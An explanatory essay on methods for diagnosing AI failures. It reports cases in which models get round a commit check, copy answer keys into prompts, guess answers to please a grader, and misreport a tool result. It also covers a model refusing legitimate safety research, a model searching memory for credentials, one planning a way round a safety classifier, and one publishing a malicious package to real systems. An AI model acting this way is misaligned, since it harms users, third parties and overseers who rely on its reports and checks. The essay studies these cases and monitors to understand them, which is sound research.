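Investigators found that the suspicious explanation was partly right for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot. They gave it the simple job of setting up an automatic check for type errors (mismatched kinds of data) in a software library. The check had to run whenever someone committed a change (recorded it in the project's history). The model then had to add a small marker file and commit it.

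The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate the prompt by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13 percent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", along with claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

These remarks suggest that Kimi was avoiding effort, and the investigators tested two predictions. If effort was the reason, Kimi should use workarounds less often when there are fewer existing errors, and its use of them did fall smoothly with the number of errors. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it would sometimes recommend doing so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

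The result about the number of errors doesn't rule out inability, because fewer errors make the job easier as well as shorter, and a model that works around problems it can't solve might show the same trend. Kimi fixed all the errors in other runs, which is stronger evidence against inability. The workaround therefore fits the definition of a goal failure, since Kimi could have done what the user wanted but was disposed to do less.

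The investigators also tried to find out whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove, by looking for a cover-up. They let Kimi choose the scope of a later review of its work, where only a broad review would catch the workaround. If Kimi wanted to hide the workaround, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest fix. The investigators never saw this difference.

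The investigators conclude that Kimi's laziness was real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, meaning knowingly acting against the user. They do not treat this lack of evidence as proof that there was none. Kimi may have recognized the choice as a test or found it confusing, or it may have known that it was violating the user's wishes and still been unwilling to hide it.

In another test, Kimi had to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5 better at math problems in general. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software required it to state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the original behavior to poor judgment rather than an attempt to game the score. But a model that cheats only when it doesn't have to report on itself would also have stopped.

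### Two ways to calculate one answer and give another

Aditya and Gerson used only black-box methods. Anthropic has added evidence from inside the model to some of the investigations it publishes in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an error the model made even though the right answer was plain in its own writing.

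During training, the model worked on a geometry problem and calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimeters, but then wrote 48. It complained that it kept writing 48 by accident and switched between the two answers several times. Its last line of working gave 24, but its final answer was 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with incorrect training labels. On this problem, training had rewarded the answer 48.

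Anthropic's researchers examined the error with an attribution graph, which traces how internal features activate one another to produce an output. In the graph, the output "48" led back to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model processed the problem. The researchers also used an activation oracle to describe the model's internal state at a token in the problem statement, and it produced the explanation "the standard answer is 48".

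This is a very clear case of a model that had the right answer but gave a wrong one, yet nothing suggests that it had a goal of answering wrongly. Training had made it tend to answer 48, and that tendency overrode what it was visibly trying to do, so the error is closer to a stray association than to a goal.

The internal evidence supported this explanation by showing that the wrong answer was present before the model began calculating. The training record was just as important, because without it an investigator would have found a feature for saying "48" but not known why the model had learned it.

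A similar error in the training of Claude Mythos 5, a later model, had a different cause. In one episode Anthropic describes, the model settled on 7 as the correct answer but gave 6, reasoning that the answer key probably listed 6. Anthropic calls this "answer-key guessing". An automated classifier flagged 1.7 to 3.4 percent of training episodes for biased reasoning, depending on the stage, and answer-key guessing made up 15.5 percent of the flagged episodes. If that share was the same at every stage, answer-key guessing occurred in roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent of training episodes.

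Mythos 5 gave a wrong answer because it expected a reward for it, which makes the error a goal failure if the trainers wanted the true answer. Opus 4.6 gave a wrong answer while protesting against it. In both cases the right answer was available, but the model gave one it associated with reward. The two cases can be told apart by reading the written reasoning, but not by finding the right answer in the layers.

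### When features for deception are a false lead

In another investigation of Opus 4.6, researchers arranged for a software tool to return 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model used the tool but reported that it had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. Further internal evidence made them less suspicious.

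An attribution graph pointed to a more ordinary cause. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, one mechanism used the tool's result and favored 492, while another used the earlier calculation and favored 491. The second mechanism had the stronger effect, so the model answered 491.

Features for deception became active after the model had written 491, and the activation oracle described the reply as deceptive. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the model recognized the discrepancy after writing the number and had not inserted it to deceive. The signals of deception can't have caused the answer because they came after it, and the same is true of Gemma's judgments of its own trivia answers.

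Here the attribution graph separated the source of the number from the model's later evaluation of it, which behavior alone could hardly have shown. The graph explains less about the sentence around the number. It shows why the model gave 491 rather than 492, but it doesn't rule out a general tendency to present the model's own results as a tool's.

Timing also mattered when Anthropic investigated why Opus 4.6 refused some requests to help with AI safety research. One user wanted to disguise test prompts so that a model could not tell it was being tested, which would make the tests more realistic. Opus 4.6 refused, giving as one reason that this would undermine safety evaluations. That reason made so little sense that the researchers wondered whether it was the real one.

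Features for harmful and deceptive requests became active while the model was still reading the user's message. No further features for concealment or false excuses appeared when it gave its reasons for refusing. This supports the explanation that the model mistook a legitimate request for a harmful one. The model's behavior had already suggested this, since small changes to the prompt often removed the refusals. The absence of concealment features adds less support, because its value as evidence depends on how reliably those features would appear if the model were making an excuse.

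Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or withholding ability, in biology. It suppressed internal directions associated with being evaluated and with refusing requests, then gave the model questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning. The model's scores did not change significantly, which is evidence against sandbagging triggered by those directions. But in models that researchers have made to sandbag, correcting one kind of sandbagging often leaves another intact, so the result doesn't rule out other kinds in Opus 4.6.

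### Knowing that an action is risky

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes actions that crossed boundaries in pursuit of a user's goal. In one session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and said so, but the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

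Features for security risks and unsafe code became active during the search, and written descriptions of the model's internal state mentioned extracting secrets. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model registered the danger, but not as evidence that it knew the search was wrong. Other features became active when the model persisted after failures or made partial progress. The researchers speculate that the model's drive to complete the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

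In a second session, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model agreed with the classifier, then planned to work around it by having the user add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy became active, although the text mentioned neither. But the descriptions of the model's internal state presented the workaround as legitimate. The features may have reflected that the model was getting around a check, without reflecting any belief that this was wrong.

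A feature's name can mislead in simpler ways. When a bug left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, the model considered emptying them instead, and did so. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active as it considered this, even though emptying the files was a valid solution. In steering experiments, features for transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because drawing attention to a violation can make the model more cautious. Investigators therefore can't assume that an active feature of this kind pushed the model toward the violation.

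### The model that called the internet a simulation

Anthropic's most detailed investigation of this kind concerns Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems during a hacking exercise. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model described the internet as simulated throughout its reasoning.

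In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. After more tests, the company decided it should not have based such a strong claim on the model's own statements. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, and judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent of them as real. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, at least out of context.

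The researchers next reran the model from a point just before it committed to the attack, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. If a sincere belief in the simulation was driving its actions, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely. The stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model continued in about 45 percent of runs with or without it. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of runs.

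Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. This explanation places the failure between a mistake and a deliberate violation. The behavioral tests can't show whether the model's belief was sincere, so the researchers also looked for signs of unspoken doubt.

One tool compared the model's internal states with those that usually come before a given word. Words that signal doubt, such as "perhaps", registered at 11.6 percent of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, only about 1.4 times the 8.2 percent in a matched control. A second tool, which describes internal states in prose, indicated that the environment was real in 44 (19 percent) of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. To interpret that rate, an investigator would need the rate for a model that really was in a simulation.

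The prose descriptions also suggested rationalization in 103 of the model's 2,430 answers to follow-up questions that described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. Anthropic notes that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe an answer that argues for continuing. In a related incident with another model, the researchers found the signal in 10 of 210 answers that justified continuing, but no reliable signal in answers where the model agreed to stop. This comparison doesn't rule out Anthropic's alternative explanation, because answers that agree to stop contain no argument for continuing.

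Anthropic says the internal evidence is inconclusive on its own but weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But written reasoning can also mislead. An automated monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning.

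Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince a broad audience. In the Mythos 5 case, a difference of a few percentage points in the model's internal states is harder for an outsider to assess than the fact that it kept attacking after seeing better evidence.

### Whether the errors are consistent

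Hägele and colleagues take a statistical approach in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which needs neither the model's reasoning nor its layers. To separate consistent error (bias) from inconsistent error (variance), they run a model repeatedly on the same task. Squared error gives a simple version of the split. Write the correct answer to the planet question as $y = (0, 0, 1, 0)$, with a 1 for option C, and write the model's answer in one run, $x$, the same way. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over many runs, then

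$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar{x}-y\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table applies this to four invented models.

| Answers over many runs | Bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C 40%, A 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
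| C 40%, and A, B and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Always A | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A, B and D a third each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |

When two models are right equally often, the one that keeps giving the same wrong answer makes more coherent errors. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size varied by experiment, though larger models were more incoherent in several settings. The researchers expect future failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

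That conclusion concerns how models fail overall. The measure is much less useful for explaining a particular error, because either a stable misconception or deliberate withholding could produce an incoherence of zero. For example, Opus 4.6 had memorized the number 48, and that memory pushed it toward the same wrong number even though it was not a goal.

A motive can also produce incoherent errors. The model in the last row never gives the right answer, and it might be avoiding that answer on purpose while choosing at random among the others. Kimi's workarounds are a more realistic example. If each run counts as either a workaround or an honest fix, a workaround rate of 13 percent gives an incoherence of 87 percent. Yet the investigators concluded that the workarounds came from a real disposition to avoid effort, because the rate changed when they changed the amount of work. Repeated runs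 of the same task could not have shown this.
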